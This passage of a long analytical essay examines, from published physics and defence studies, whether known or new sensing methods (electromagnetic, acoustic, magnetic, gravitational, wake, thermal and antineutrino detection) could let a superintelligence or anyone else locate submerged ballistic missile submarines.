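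A sensor's range also depends on natural noise. For several signatures, physicists know very well how fast the signal fades but know much less about the noise.

### Radio, radar and light

Seawater conducts electricity because it is salty. An electromagnetic wave entering it drives electric currents, which turn the wave's energy into heat. The distance over which the wave falls to 37% of its strength (a factor of e, about 2.7) is its skin depth:

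δ = 1 / √(π f μ₀ σ)

Here f is the frequency, μ₀ is the magnetic constant (4π × 10⁻⁷) and σ is the conductivity of seawater, about 4 siemens per metre. The skin depth is about 250 metres at 1 hertz, 25 metres at 100 hertz and 2.5 metres at 10,000 hertz. At radar frequencies of billions of hertz, it is about a centimetre or less. Radar can therefore be used to study the sea surface, but it cannot detect a hull at patrol depth.

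A 60-hertz signal from a submarine's electrical machinery would have a skin depth of 32 metres in seawater, so a kilometre of water would weaken it by a factor of more than 20 trillion. The signal could pass through less water by going straight up and then through the air, but 150 metres of water would still weaken it about a hundredfold before it spreads out through the air. Stefanick cites studies that found a submarine's electric field falls below natural noise within tens of metres.

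A superintelligence could not get around this limit, because it depends only on the signal's frequency and the properties of the water. Only signals that change very slowly travel far. At one cycle every 1,000 seconds the skin depth is about 8 kilometres, so the sea hardly weakens the almost steady magnetic field of a steel hull.

The formula does not apply to visible light, and water is fairly transparent to blue and green. But even in very clear water, blue-green light falls by a factor of e roughly every 40 metres. A lidar pulse has to go down and come back, so absorption makes light returning from 200 metres about 22,000 times weaker, and light returning from 500 metres about 70 billion times weaker. Lisman (2019), in *Non-acoustic Submarine Detection*, a primer for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, put the reach of current lidar at up to 200 metres and said some people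 projected 500. On these figures, reaching 500 metres would require a system that could work with about three million times less light.

Some of that could come from stronger lasers, but a satellite's laser has to be safe for people's eyes. Stefanick cites a model in which a pulse needs about 1 joule for a satellite to detect the sea's faint reflection, while 5 joules approaches the safety limit. He calculates that a satellite covering about 7 kilometres a second, which might need three pulses on a hull 10 metres wide, would have to fire some 2,000 pulses a second. At 1 joule each, that takes a 2-kilowatt beam. Clouds would still block it, and they cover the Taiwan Strait between 50% and nearly 80% of the time.

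Turbulence from a submarine can also make some marine organisms glow. Lisman recounts how Allied forces found and sank a German submarine in 1918 after it passed through glowing plankton in the Strait of Gibraltar. This light only has to travel from the organisms to the sensor. But whales and schools of fish set off the same glow, and a sensor can only detect it on dark nights and in waters where the organisms live.

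### Sound

Sound travels farther through the sea than a submarine's other traces. Engineers measure its strength in decibels, and a drop of 10 decibels means a tenfold drop in power. Seawater absorbs about 1 decibel per kilometre at 10,000 hertz, but a 100-hertz sound can cross 1,000 kilometres and lose only a few decibels to absorption. Low-frequency sound therefore weakens mainly by spreading out, and the distance at which it can be detected depends on how loud the submarine is compared with the sea's background noise.

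When sound spreads evenly in all directions, the range at which a listener can hear a submarine falls tenfold if the boat becomes 20 decibels quieter or the sea becomes 20 decibels noisier. Stefanick reports that shipping has recently raised the noise in the Barents Sea, one of Russia's bastions, by about 10 decibels a decade. By the same rule, each 10-decibel rise cuts the range to about a third.

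Conditions within a single sea can vary more than this. In the deep centre of the South China Sea, background noise can be 100 times greater in one season than in another. East of Hainan, a small change in direction can alter the loss of sound along its path by 20 to 30 decibels, as much as a factor of 1,000 in power.

Rand's (2023) doctoral dissertation on quantum sensors and deterrence, *Schrodinger's Technology Is Here and Not*, estimates that sonar could detect a noisy submarine from 100 to 1,000 kilometres away. Recent estimates are much shorter. A Chinese study cited by Stefanick modelled how far away American systems could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, south-west of Okinawa. It estimated that a slow submarine could be heard from 1 to 6 kilometres away with a cable of microphones towed by a ship, and from 5 to 63 kilometres away with large arrays fixed to the seabed.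 A fast submarine could be audible up to 90 kilometres away. A missile submarine on patrol has good reason to move slowly, and new discoveries about sound would not increase the noise it makes.

### The hull's magnetism

The Earth's magnetic field magnetises a steel hull, which then behaves like a weak bar magnet with a north pole at one end and a south pole at the other. Each pole's field falls with the square of the distance. But the poles have opposite signs, so from far away they nearly cancel, and only the difference between them remains. On the line through both poles, at distance r from the middle of a magnet of length L, this difference is proportional to

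1/(r − L/2)² − 1/(r + L/2)² ≈ 2L/r³

The magnet's field therefore falls with the cube of the distance. In full, it is B = μ₀m / 2πr³, where m is the magnetic moment, a measure of the magnet's overall strength. To the side, the field is half as strong. Turning the formula around gives the range d of a sensor that can pick out a field as small as B_min:

d = (μ₀m / 2πB_min)^(1/3)

A sensor 1,000 times more sensitive therefore has only 10 times the range. The gain is smaller if natural noise keeps the sensor from reaching its full sensitivity.

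In an MIT bachelor's thesis, *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, Coy (2025) modelled a typical large submarine, the American Columbia-class SSBN, as a steel ellipsoid near Hawaii, 171 metres long and 13 metres wide. Its magnetic moment was one to two million ampere-square-metres, depending mostly on its heading. With the lower figure, the submarine's field one kilometre away is 0.2 nanotesla (billionths of a tesla, the unit of magnetic field), compared with about 50,000 nanotesla for the Earth's own field.

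The table applies the formula to this hull. The last column assumes, as Rand does, that the crew cancels 99% of the magnetism by treating the hull in port and running current through coils on board.

| Smallest field the system can pick out | Where the figure comes from | Range | Range with 99% cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nanotesla | Low end of the sea's varying background, in Rand | 0.6 km | 0.1 km |
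| 0.01 nanotesla | Noise left after processing in an airborne test that Coy cites | 2.7 km | 0.6 km |
| 0.001 nanotesla | Roughly the sensor noise of today's naval detectors | 5.8 km | 1.3 km |
| 0.0001 nanotesla | Superconducting sensors that measure brain activity | 12.6 km | 2.7 km |
| 0.0000001 nanotesla | Best laboratory sensors | 126 km | 27 km |

The bottom row shows that the cube law alone doesn't rule out long ranges. If the sea were magnetically silent, the best laboratory sensors could find an untreated hull from over 100 kilometres away, but noise prevents this. Rand estimates that the sea's magnetic background varies by 1 to 100 nanotesla, mainly with the tides, which is 5 to 500 times the hull's field at one kilometre. Tides change slowly, so processing can remove much of this variation. In the airborne test that Coy cites, which used a superconducting sensor, random fluctuations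 of about 0.01 nanotesla remained after processing. With that much noise, even a perfect sensor would have a range of only 2.7 kilometres.

Rand's own estimates of detection range are shorter. She required a signal ten times the sensor's noise, to limit false alarms, and assumed that the navy had cancelled 99% of the hull's magnetism. Under these assumptions, a modern helium sensor had a range of 200 metres, a superconducting one 1,800 metres and the most sensitive laboratory type 3,800 metres. Even with poorer cancellation, she expected no magnetic sensor to reach beyond about 10 kilometres. Coy also put the upper limit at about 10 kilometres, but cites Rand's dissertation for the method, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

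Rand and Coy also disagree about the strength of the hull's magnetic field. Working backwards from Rand's ranges gives a field about 25 times weaker than Coy's, while another estimate she quotes, for a smaller submarine, is about eight times stronger than Coy's. Because the detection range depends on the cube root of the field strength, this 200-fold disagreement changes the range by a factor of only about six.

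Two sensors some distance apart pick up nearly the same natural fluctuations, so subtracting one reading from the other removes much of the noise. Rand cites a calculation that quantum entanglement, a link between particles that correlates their measurements, could lower the background by a further 25%. By the cube law, that would extend the range by only about 10%.

Quantum magnetometers are already in use, since the helium sensors on naval aircraft rely on a quantum effect. Rand and Coy both expect gradual improvement. Rand estimates that even at a range of 10 kilometres, watching the whole ocean would take about a million floating sensors. Watching a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres would take about 32,000, or more than 400,000 at the 2.7-kilometre range that the airborne test implies.

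### A Chinese sensor on a drone

In April 2025, researchers at the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, the country's largest aerospace defence contractor, published a trial of a quantum magnetometer that hangs on a 20-metre cable below a drone. Its main advantage, according to The Star's *China unveils drone-mounted quantum device for submarine detection in South China Sea* (2025), a report from the South China Morning Post, is that it works in any orientation because it uses several signals from rubidium atoms. Standard naval sensors have blind spots near the equator, where the Earth's magnetic field is almost horizontal. The team also claims it costs far less than the sensor NATO navies use.

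The designers give it a sensitivity of 0.008 nanotesla, which by the formula above would let it detect Coy's hull at about 2.9 kilometres. But in a trial off Weihai, on China's east coast, its accuracy was 0.849 nanotesla after the team corrected its errors. That is about 100 times coarser and reduces the range to about 600 metres. This comparison slightly understates the sensor's performance, because survey error also includes slow drifts and position mistakes, which matter less when an aircraft is looking for a brief signal.

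The drone mapped a rectangle of 400 by 300 metres. Two separate surveys of it had a correlation of 99.8%, so the team did measure the sensor's stability. The Star's report mentions neither a submarine target nor a test by anyone outside the project. It says the published trials did not include the extreme conditions a military sensor would have to withstand. The claim that the device could also detect a submarine's wake comes from unnamed "previous studies", not from the trial.

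The claim became broader as it spread. 19FortyFive, a defence website, said Beijing claimed it could track American attack submarines and SSBNs, and presented the drone sensor as the first piece of evidence to examine. No measurement taken off Weihai supports that claim. The sensor would be most clearly useful in the South China Sea, where the blind spots are a real problem and China has its own SSBNs to protect.

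### Gravity

A submarine has to weigh the same as the water it displaces, or it would sink or rise. The inverse-square part of its gravity therefore almost exactly matches that of the water it replaces, and the remaining effect comes from how its mass is arranged inside the hull. To stay upright, a submarine keeps its centre of mass slightly below its centre of buoyancy. If the gap is half a metre, a 21,000-tonne submarine changes gravity one kilometre away by about one part in 10¹³. Good portable gravimeters can measure a change of about one part in 10⁹. Closer in, the uneven spread of heavy machinery and light compartments adds a comparable amount, but that part fades even faster with distance.

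Rand cites a proposal for a quantum gravimeter, not yet built, that would use 100 qubits, the basic units of a quantum device, and could detect a submarine from about 200 metres. Published operating depths for American nuclear submarines reach about 240 metres, so an aircraft carrying the gravimeter might miss a submarine directly below. Gravity measurements also take time, which is a problem when the target is moving.

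Natural noise is also severe. A gravimeter cannot distinguish gravity from its own acceleration, and a ship's acceleration in a swell is vastly greater than any a submarine's gravity could cause. Comparing two sensors side by side cancels most of that motion, but it also cancels most of the submarine's signal. Sand waves on the seabed, which can be over 15 metres high, also change the local gravity. One advantage for the searcher is that a crew cannot switch off or shield their submarine's gravity.

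### Humps and waves at the surface

A moving submarine pushes water aside, and the sea above it rises slightly. Lisman, using a figure from Stefanick's earlier work, gives a hump of 1.6 centimetres for an Ohio-class SSBN moving at 10 metres a second at a depth of 100 metres. But 10 metres a second is nearly 20 knots, and an SSBN on patrol goes much more slowly. The hump's height depends on the square of the speed, so at five knots it would be only about a millimetre. At twice the depth it would be between a quarter and an eighth of that. Lisman doubts that radar satellites can detect a rise of even a millimetre on a surface that wind and swell move by metres.

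A moving submarine also makes a V-shaped pattern of surface waves, known as a Kelvin wake. Its strength falls exponentially with depth, by a factor of

e^(−gD/U²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, D the depth and U the speed. At 10 metres a second and 100 metres down, this weakens the waves about 18,000 times. At five knots it weakens them by a factor of about 10⁶⁴, so there is effectively no Kelvin wake at all. No improvement in radar could recover it. A fast boat just below the surface is a different matter, and a satellite may well see its waves.

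### Waves inside the sea

The sea is layered, with warmer or less salty water lying on top of colder or saltier water. The layers differ in density by as little as a tenth of one percent, so when something lifts one, gravity pulls it back only weakly. The layer overshoots, and an internal wave moves slowly away. Such waves can be metres high but raise the surface by a centimetre or less.

A submarine makes internal waves by pushing layers of water apart and by mixing them in its turbulent wake. The mixed water then flattens and spreads sideways, which can make a trail that reaches the surface some distance behind the hull.

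Exponential decay with depth rules out detecting a submarine by its Kelvin wake, but it weakens internal waves much less. At five knots, the longest surface waves a submarine makes are about four metres long, and their motion dies out within a metre or so of water. Internal waves are much longer because gravity pulls a displaced layer of water back more weakly than it pulls back the sea surface. If a displaced layer takes about ten minutes to rise and fall, a submarine at the same speed travels about 1.5 kilometres during one cycle, and the waves behind it are roughly that long. Waves of this length can disturb the whole upper ocean. They create gentle surface currents that bunch up small ripples in some places and smooth them out in others, and radar can detect the difference.

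The turbulent wake also fades slowly. According to the textbook result for a self-propelled body in uniform water, the speed of the stirred water is inversely proportional to the distance behind the boat to the power 4/5. Ten times farther back, that speed is only about six times lower, whereas the hull's magnetic field is 1,000 times weaker at ten times the distance. In a layered sea the wake decays differently because the layers stop it from spreading upwards. Laboratory wakes last much longer in layered water than in uniform water.

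None of this shows that anyone can pick out the trail, because tides, wind and the shape of the seabed constantly make internal waves everywhere, and displacements of several metres are common. Stefanick quotes a Chinese simulation of radar images of a submerged body's wake, which found that the wake could be identified "under appropriate circumstances". The chance of identifying it fell dramatically if the body was slow or deep, the wind was strong, or the radar was too far away relative to its own speed. The last condition counts against satellites, which are much farther from the sea than aircraft.

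Rand also considers a radar that would use entangled photons to separate faint echoes from noise. She reports that the technology is too immature to predict what resolution it might reach. A better radar would show the surface more clearly, including all its natural patterns.

### Magnetic fields made by wakes

Seawater contains charged particles, so when it moves through the Earth's magnetic field it generates weak electric currents, which have their own magnetic field. A titanium submarine, or one with perfect magnetic cancellation, would still produce this field by moving the water.

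*Vessel Length Estimation from Magnetic Wake Signature* (2025) shows how to calculate the magnetic field of a vessel's wake. It starts with the wake's motion in water of limited depth, then solves the standard equations of electromagnetism in the air, water and seabed together, one wavelength at a time. To simplify the equations, it treats the total magnetic field in the water as equal to the Earth's, which is safe because the wake's own field is far smaller. The calculation assumes the wake's shape is already known, and it doesn't establish that a sensor could find a wake.

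In the air, a wave's field falls by a factor of e for every sixth of a wavelength in height. A drone 20 metres up would therefore receive almost none of the field from a surface wave four metres long, but nearly all of the field from an internal wave 1.5 kilometres long.

A rough size for the field near the moving water is

b ≈ μ₀σ v B D

where v is the speed of the water, D the width of the moving region and B the Earth's field. Take a wake 50 metres wide in which the water still moves at a millimetre a second. The formula gives about 0.01 nanotesla, which is about equal to the noise left in the airborne test. Today's best magnetometers could measure a field of that size in a shielded room, so sensitivity is not the main obstacle.

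Other moving water also makes magnetic fields. By the same reasoning, an ordinary swell one metre in amplitude produces about a nanotesla near the surface, 100 times the wake's field. Swell is easier to filter out because it has a regular rhythm. The fields made by animals may be harder to remove. *Magnetic signature of vertically migrating aggregations in the ocean* (2022) modelled the field made by swarms of sea creatures that drag water with them as they swim up or down together. The rough formula above comes from its scaling. In the model, the magnetic signature extended sideways well beyond the moving water. A swarm 100 metres across, pushing water at a centimetre a second, would produce about 0.25 nanotesla, more than Coy's hull does at a kilometre.

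If submarine wakes behave the same way, the wider spread would let a searcher pass some distance to one side and still detect the field. But nobody knows how often the sea produces a similar pattern without a submarine. The calculations for vessels and for swarms both come from models, and The Star's report gives no measurements for its claim about wakes.

### Heat

A submarine moving at five knots might release 30 megawatts of waste heat from its reactor into a wake 20 metres wide. This would warm the water in the wake by about 0.01 degrees Celsius. The warmed water rises until it reaches water of its own density, which is only about one metre up if the sea's temperature changes by 0.01 degrees per metre of depth. The heat therefore stays at depth, where infrared cameras cannot detect it because they record only the top fraction of a millimetre of the sea.

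An underwater vehicle can still leave a visible trail of warmer water at the surface even if it discharges no hot water. The sea has a very thin top layer that is slightly cooler than the water just below, because it loses heat to the air. *Revealing Imaging Characteristics of Thermal Wakes from Underwater Vehicles Without Cooling-Water Discharge* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes how a moving vehicle pushes warmer water up into this layer. Researchers once attributed such trails to cooling water. This is fairly good evidence for the discovery argument, since the effect follows from known laws but researchers identified it only recently.

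The team collected 161,485 infrared frames of small underwater vehicles over three years, mostly at Tianjin Port but also in lakes, in light to strong winds. The wakes were about 42 times as long as the vehicles and lasted several minutes. In over 93% of cases, the wake was fainter than its background.

A wake consists of many small swirls of warmer water, and wind makes swirls too. Most importantly, Zhang and colleagues found no difference between the two kinds in how they changed over time, in their spatial detail or in the other statistical properties they tested. In one example, a swirl from the wake matched two of the wind's swirls more closely than it matched another swirl from the same wake. Standard detection software, which looks for small, sharp targets, failed.

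The trail as a whole did stand out, because its swirls lay along the vehicle's path, while the wind's swirls lay along fronts. Searching for long, path-shaped patterns might therefore reveal a trail that examining each spot separately would miss. But the team used the vehicles' known paths to help mark the wakes in its images, and a searcher would not know the submarine's path. The vehicles were also small and operated in lakes and a port. A full-size SSBN would displace far more water, but it would be hundreds of metres down in a layered sea, and nobody has shown that its trail reaches the cool layer at the surface.

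### Where the calculation settles the question

Radio, radar aimed at the hull, gravity and the Kelvin wake of a slow boat all fall so far short of revealing a submarine that errors in the estimates could not change the conclusion. The calculations depend on well-tested laws and simple properties such as saltiness, speed and depth, so a superintelligence would get the same answers. Detecting a reactor by its neutrinos involves different physics, so these calculations do not apply to it.

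Hull magnetism is a less certain case. The hull's magnetic field follows the cube law closely enough that a few sensors could not plausibly watch a whole ocean. But the detection range of a few kilometres depends on how much noise remains after processing, and Coy notes that others still have to characterise that noise properly. If a superintelligence could predict the sea's magnetic fluctuations ten times better than people can, the range would roughly double. That would help an aircraft crew that already knew roughly where to look, but most of the ocean would remain unsearched.

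That leaves wakes and internal waves, and the known laws alone are not enough to determine whether these could reveal a submarine. To rule them out, we would need to know how strong a deep, slow SSBN's trail is when it reaches a sensor, how long it lasts in different seas, and how often natural processes produce something that looks the same. The answers depend on how the water is layered, which changes with place, season and weather. Researchers can simulate some of this, but Zhang and colleagues describe earlier simulations of thermal wakes as too idealised to capture the complex backgrounds of real scenes.

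Within ocean physics, the trail a submarine leaves is the strongest support for the idea that a superintelligence could discover a new way to detect submarines. The trail may already be in satellite images that nobody knows how to read, so finding it might not require a new physical law or a more sensitive instrument. A superintelligence would need to learn what a real trail looks like, most naturally by comparing images with the known tracks of submarines, which a navy has for its own boats. The comparison might also reveal nothing, because a careful crew's trail may never rise above the background clutter.

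## Detecting a submarine's reactor by its neutrinos

A submarine's reactor emits neutrinos whenever it runs. The sea does not stop them, and there is no known way to shield, suppress or fake the signal, according to Nu Tools' *Quick Introduction to Neutrino Detectors* (2020). A decoy could play a recording of a ballistic missile submarine's sound, but it would need its own reactor to imitate the neutrinos.

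This makes neutrinos the best test in known physics of what an exotic sensor could do. Physicists have measured every quantity needed to calculate how many a detector would catch.

### How a reactor makes them and a tank catches them

When a uranium nucleus splits, it leaves two fragments with too many neutrons to be stable. Each fragment decays about three times, and each decay releases one antineutrino, the neutrino's antimatter counterpart. One fission therefore yields about six antineutrinos, according to the review *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues, 2019). Physicists in this field usually call these neutrinos too.

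The standard detector is a large tank of water or of scintillator, a liquid that gives off light when a charged particle crosses it. Very rarely, an antineutrino hits a proton in a hydrogen nucleus and turns it into a neutron and a positron, the electron's antiparticle, in a reaction called inverse beta decay. Only about two of the six antineutrinos from each fission have enough energy for this reaction.

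The positron makes a flash of light at once. The neutron wanders until a nucleus captures it, which makes another flash within 200 millionths of a second and about 15 centimetres of the first. Few other processes produce such a pair. Adding a little gadolinium, a metal that captures neutrons very readily, makes the second flash easier to see.

### Checking the figure of one event a day

A common rule of thumb is that a 1,000-tonne water detector 10 kilometres from a reactor of 150 megawatts would register about one neutrino a day. The rate is

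R = (P / E) × σ × n / (4πL²)

where P is the reactor's thermal power, E the energy released per fission, n the number of hydrogen nuclei in the tank and L the distance. The cross-section σ expresses the probability of the reaction as an area. Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, uses 6.1 × 10⁻⁴³ square centimetres per fission of uranium-235.

At 150 megawatts the reactor splits about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ nuclei and emits 2.8 × 10¹⁹ antineutrinos a second. Ten kilometres away these have spread over a sphere of 1.26 × 10¹³ square centimetres, so about 2.2 million cross each square centimetre every second. The tank holds 6.7 × 10³¹ hydrogen nuclei. Multiplying these two figures by the chance that an antineutrino reacts with a nucleus gives 1.3 reactions a day, out of some 190 million billion antineutrinos that pass through the tank. Lasserre, Fechner and colleagues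 (2010), in *SNIF*, a proposal for a huge undersea detector, expect to record 80% of reactions, which leaves about one a day, so the rule of thumb is right.

But 150 megawatts is close to full power for a submarine. At five knots it might need about 30 megawatts, the figure used above for its waste heat, and the same tank would then record one event every five days.

The table scales the full-power result to larger detectors and longer distances for a stationary reactor. Beyond about 50 kilometres there is a further loss, because many of the antineutrinos change into types that inverse beta decay cannot register, leaving about 57% detectable.

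| Detector | At 10 km | At 100 km | At 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes of water | 1 a day | 2 a year | 1 in 46 years |
| Super-Kamiokande, Japan (22,500 usable tonnes of water) | 23 a day | 49 a year | 1 in 2 years |
| JUNO, China (20,000 tonnes of scintillator) | 27 a day | 56 a year | 1 in 2 years |
| Proposed by Lasserre and colleagues (138,000 tonnes of scintillator) | 160 a day | 320 a year | 3 a year |
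| One million tonnes of water | 1,000 a day | 2,200 a year | 22 a year |

Bernstein and colleagues reach a similar answer. They calculate that a detector containing 335,000 tonnes of water would need a year to rule out a hidden 50-megawatt reactor 1,000 kilometres away, even if the detector worked perfectly and there were no background signal.

The Debrief's *Antineutrino Detection Breakthrough Using Pure Water Captures Signal from Distant Nuclear Reactor* reported that the SNO+ experiment in Canada detected reactor antineutrinos in pure water, even though the nearest reactor was about 150 miles away. But nuclear power stations are many times more powerful than a submarine's reactor, and they don't move.

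### A reactor that moves

If a submarine passes a detector in a straight line at speed v, and its closest distance is L, the expected number of events is the rate at that distance multiplied by πL/v. For a submarine passing 10 kilometres away at five knots, πL/v is about 3.4 hours. A 1,000-tonne detector would then have about a 3% chance of recording even one event if the reactor were running at 30 megawatts. At 20 knots and 150 megawatts, the chance at the same distance would be about 4%.

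These are close because the number of events depends on power divided by speed. Slowing down makes a submarine harder to detect by its neutrinos only if its power falls faster than its speed. In Hallsjö's reference model, power rises with the cube of speed, so a boat at a quarter of its top speed would produce a sixteenth as many events as at top speed. In practice, the reactor must still power the crew's heating, air and electronics, which limits how far its power can fall.

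The remedy is to put big detectors where submarines have to pass close by. Hallsjö modelled a 20,000-tonne detector 300 metres down in the Strait of Gibraltar and a 100-megawatt submarine passing at 18 knots about three kilometres away, the farthest the model allowed. Over six hours, the detector would record an average of 1.6 events from the submarine and 0.11 from background. If two or more events triggered an alarm, it would catch the submarine 51% of the time and raise a false alarm in about 0.55% of six-hour periods, or once every 45 days. Three detectors across the strait would do considerably better.

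Hallsjö's assumption that the strait is six kilometres wide looks optimistic. The strait is about 13 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a submarine might pass a single detector at twice the distance and produce half the signal.

The assumed background matters more. Cosmic rays produce muons, particles that reach deep into the sea and create radioactive isotopes whose decays look just like an antineutrino's two flashes. Lasserre and colleagues estimated how many would remain at different depths. Scaling their figures to a 20,000-tonne tank at 500 metres gives about four false events a day from these isotopes alone. Hallsjö assumes 0.44 a day from all sources at 300 metres, where there are more muons.

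With ten times Hallsjö's background, the operators would need five events instead of two to raise an alarm if they wanted to keep the same rate of false alarms. The chance of detecting the submarine would fall from 51% to about 14%.

Wider waters need far more detectors. Hallsjö estimates that matching the Gibraltar result across the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, about 800 kilometres of water, would take about 133 detectors containing 2.7 million tonnes of scintillator. An SSBN that never crossed this barrier would remain hidden. Hallsjö concludes that such a barrier could only supplement listening systems, and describes the estimated sensitivities as upper bounds because the modelled submarine does nothing to avoid detection.

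### Other reactors, and the missing direction

Nuclear power stations also emit antineutrinos. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that these would cause 65 to 2,000 events a year in a detector containing 100,000 tonnes of water, with the fewest in the southern hemisphere and the most near clusters of reactors. That is 0.2 to 5.5 events a day, while a submarine running at full power 100 kilometres away for a whole day would add about 0.6. Making the detector purer would not remove this background, because it comes from real antineutrinos.

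The Earth's radioactivity also adds background antineutrinos. They have low energies, so operators can discard all events below an energy threshold, but in the design of Lasserre and colleagues this removes 28% of the signal.

If the operators knew where each antineutrino came from, they could subtract those from power stations. But inverse beta decay obscures the direction, because the neutron carries away most of the momentum and then scatters before it is captured. When an antineutrino hits an electron instead, the electron recoils roughly along the antineutrino's path, though this happens about a fifth as often in the same mass of water.

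If detectors can't tell which direction neutrinos came from, a searcher can still locate a reactor by comparing event counts at several detectors. Lasserre and colleagues simulated this with four 138,000-tonne detectors about 250 kilometres from a hidden 300-megawatt reactor on land. With the detectors 1,500 metres down, a year of data was enough to locate the reactor to within 55 kilometres in 68% of trials. A submarine at five knots can cross that distance in six hours. Jocher and Bondy (2013) more optimistically concluded that one or two detectors of about 100,000 tonnes could locate a reactor of the same power a few hundred kilometres away, but their reactor was also stationary.

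Searchers could carry a neutrino detector towards the submarine. The Applied Antineutrino Physics Workshop's *SNIFR* (2023), the abstract of a talk by Alex Goldsack of King's College London, proposes fitting one to a large commercial ship and claims a range comparable to passive sonar "in some scenarios". The claim is tentative because Goldsack's slides scale the event rate from Super-Kamiokande and leave the background for later simulation. The detector's sensitivity depends heavily on that background, and cosmic rays would add to it because a ship has no deep water above it to block them. Small detectors have worked at the surface, but these were beside reactors, where the signal is far stronger.

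### Proposals to beat the rate

All these figures assume that each atom interacts with neutrinos independently, so doubling the size of the tank doubles the number of events. If N atoms could respond together, the rate might grow as N², and even a small crystal contains so many atoms that it could outperform any tank.

In 1985 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected neutrinos with a sapphire crystal. He reported that the signal from a radioactive source fell when a second crystal blocked the path and rose again when he removed it. If the result had been right, finding submarine reactors hundreds of kilometres away would have been easy.

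The US Navy asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, to investigate. Callan, Dyson and Treiman (1987) recount in *Neutrino Detection Primer* how one official reminded them of Rutherford's "moonshine" remark and asked whether they were smarter than Rutherford. They answered with a set of theorems showing that, for any source that emits neutrinos across a wide range of energies, as a reactor does, the force on a detector can grow only in proportion to N. This ruled out Weber's result and any other crystal designed to work the same way.

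Callan and colleagues also rejected a proposal by the defence company Raytheon to detect neutrinos by measuring the faint magnetism they induce in a magnetic material. The effect exists in theory, but Callan's group calculated that the sensors of the time would have needed 10²⁴ seconds, about two million times the age of the universe, to detect it ten metres from a 1,000-megawatt reactor.

A more modest kind of cooperation does work in coherent scattering, where a neutrino bounces off a whole nucleus and all its neutrons contribute together. For heavy elements this yields about 100 times as many events per tonne as inverse beta decay. But the events are hard to detect because the nucleus recoils with only 10 to 100 electronvolts, tens of thousands of times less energy than the positron from inverse beta decay typically deposits. Physicists first observed coherent scattering in 2017, with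 neutrinos about ten times as energetic as a reactor's. In 2019, Bernstein and colleagues thought detectors based on it were unlikely to compete with ordinary ones for a decade or longer.

In 2024, Arvanitaki, Dimopoulos and Galanis revived the idea of N² detection in a different form. Their paper, *Superradiant Interactions of the Cosmic Neutrino Background, Axions, Dark Matter*, showed that neutrinos could flip the magnetic orientation, or spin, of N atoms at a rate proportional to N² if the experimenter first puts every atom into an equal mixture of two quantum states. For neutrinos left over from the Big Bang, they calculate that this raises the rate in a 10-centimetre sphere by a factor of about 10²¹. JASON's bound on forces does not obviously apply, because the detector would register changes in spin rather than a force.

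The gain depends on wavelength, however. The Big Bang's neutrinos have wavelengths of about two millimetres, some seven billion times longer than a typical reactor neutrino's. Once the sphere is much larger than the wavelength, the gain per atom is roughly N/(kR)², where R is the sphere's radius and k is 2π divided by the wavelength. For reactor neutrinos, the gain falls from 10²¹ to about 30. The gain grows with the radius, so a sphere 100 times wider might have a gain of a few thousand, but it would require holding thousands of tonnes of matter in a delicate quantum state. Reading out the signal would also be difficult. *Superradiant Interactions for Relic Detection with Entangled Nuclear Spins* (2025) calculates that the most easily observed effect for Big Bang neutrinos in such a sphere is 200 times smaller than the total rate, and presents their detection as a long-term goal.

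### What greater intelligence could buy

A superintelligence could improve nearly every part of the detector. Recording every reaction instead of 80% would increase the signal by a quarter. Rejecting muon background better would help much more in shallow straits, as the Gibraltar figures show. A superintelligence might also find ways to reconstruct each antineutrino's direction, make scintillator and light sensors far more cheaply, or build tonne-scale coherent-scattering detectors.

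A superintelligence could not make the reactor emit more neutrinos, stop them spreading out or raise the probability that one reacts with a given nucleus. Callan and colleagues calculated what an ideal detector could do within those limits, if it registered every coherent scattering and had no background. If two events are enough to report a submarine, 100 tonnes of such detectors could search 10,000 square kilometres a day for a boat running at 100 megawatts, about as much as a good sonar. Their figure for a reactor's neutrino output looks about three times too high, judging by the one they give for a real reactor, so the true limit would be nearer 3,400 square kilometres a day.

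The corrected formula gives that ideal detector a range of about two kilometres against a boat patrolling at five knots with its reactor at 30 megawatts. Searching a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres every day would take about a million tonnes of detector. Such a system is physically possible, but nobody has built such a detector at close to that scale, and two events would hardly be enough to aim a weapon.

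This is as complete an answer as physics gives to any proposal for finding submarines, but it depends on knowing σ. The same calculation can't be done for an effect nobody has thought of, because its σ hasn't been measured. The main problem with neutrinos is that they pass through the detector as easily as they pass through the sea. A new particle would probably have the same problem, as dark matter seems to, but not every signal does. Sound also crosses the sea, and a simple microphone picks it up.

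JASON's theorems come closer to covering unknown designs, because they set limits on a whole class of detectors. But they hold only under their assumptions. The primer concluded that detectors in which atoms respond together "do not work", but 37 years later Arvanitaki and colleagues found a way, using only known laws, that they might work for other neutrinos.

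## The argument that known signals are enough, and what machine learning has added

People who hold the accumulation argument think a finder could expose hidden forces by using many sensors to gather many weak known signatures and then combining them. This would not require an unknown physical effect or a new kind of detector. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, think that technologies including small satellites and machine learning could together make it possible to track submarines, mobile launchers and bombers. They add that the same technologies might also help to hide these forces.

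### What combining weak signals can do

Suppose several sensors look at the same patch of sea and each measures a different signature. Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the strength of each signature compared with the typical swing of its noise. If the noise in each sensor is independent of the others, the best way of combining the readings gives a total strength of

d = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

In the earlier example of a patrol area with 100,000 cells, a finder who accepted one false contact per look had to set the threshold at about 4.3. At that threshold, a single signature of strength 2 would reveal the submarine on about 1% of looks. Four such signatures combined would reveal it on 40% of looks, and nine on 96%. Slow progress in sensing could therefore have an abrupt effect. Mendenhall wrote in *Fluid Foundations* (2018) that the ocean's opacity could suffer "incremental erosions and/or sudden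 collapse".

The formula squares each signature's strength, so very weak signatures add almost nothing to the total. Raising the total from 2 to 4 takes three more signatures of strength 2, but 1,200 more of strength 0.1. A submarine's gravity at one kilometre is about 10,000 times too weak for a good portable instrument to measure, so including it would not noticeably change the total.

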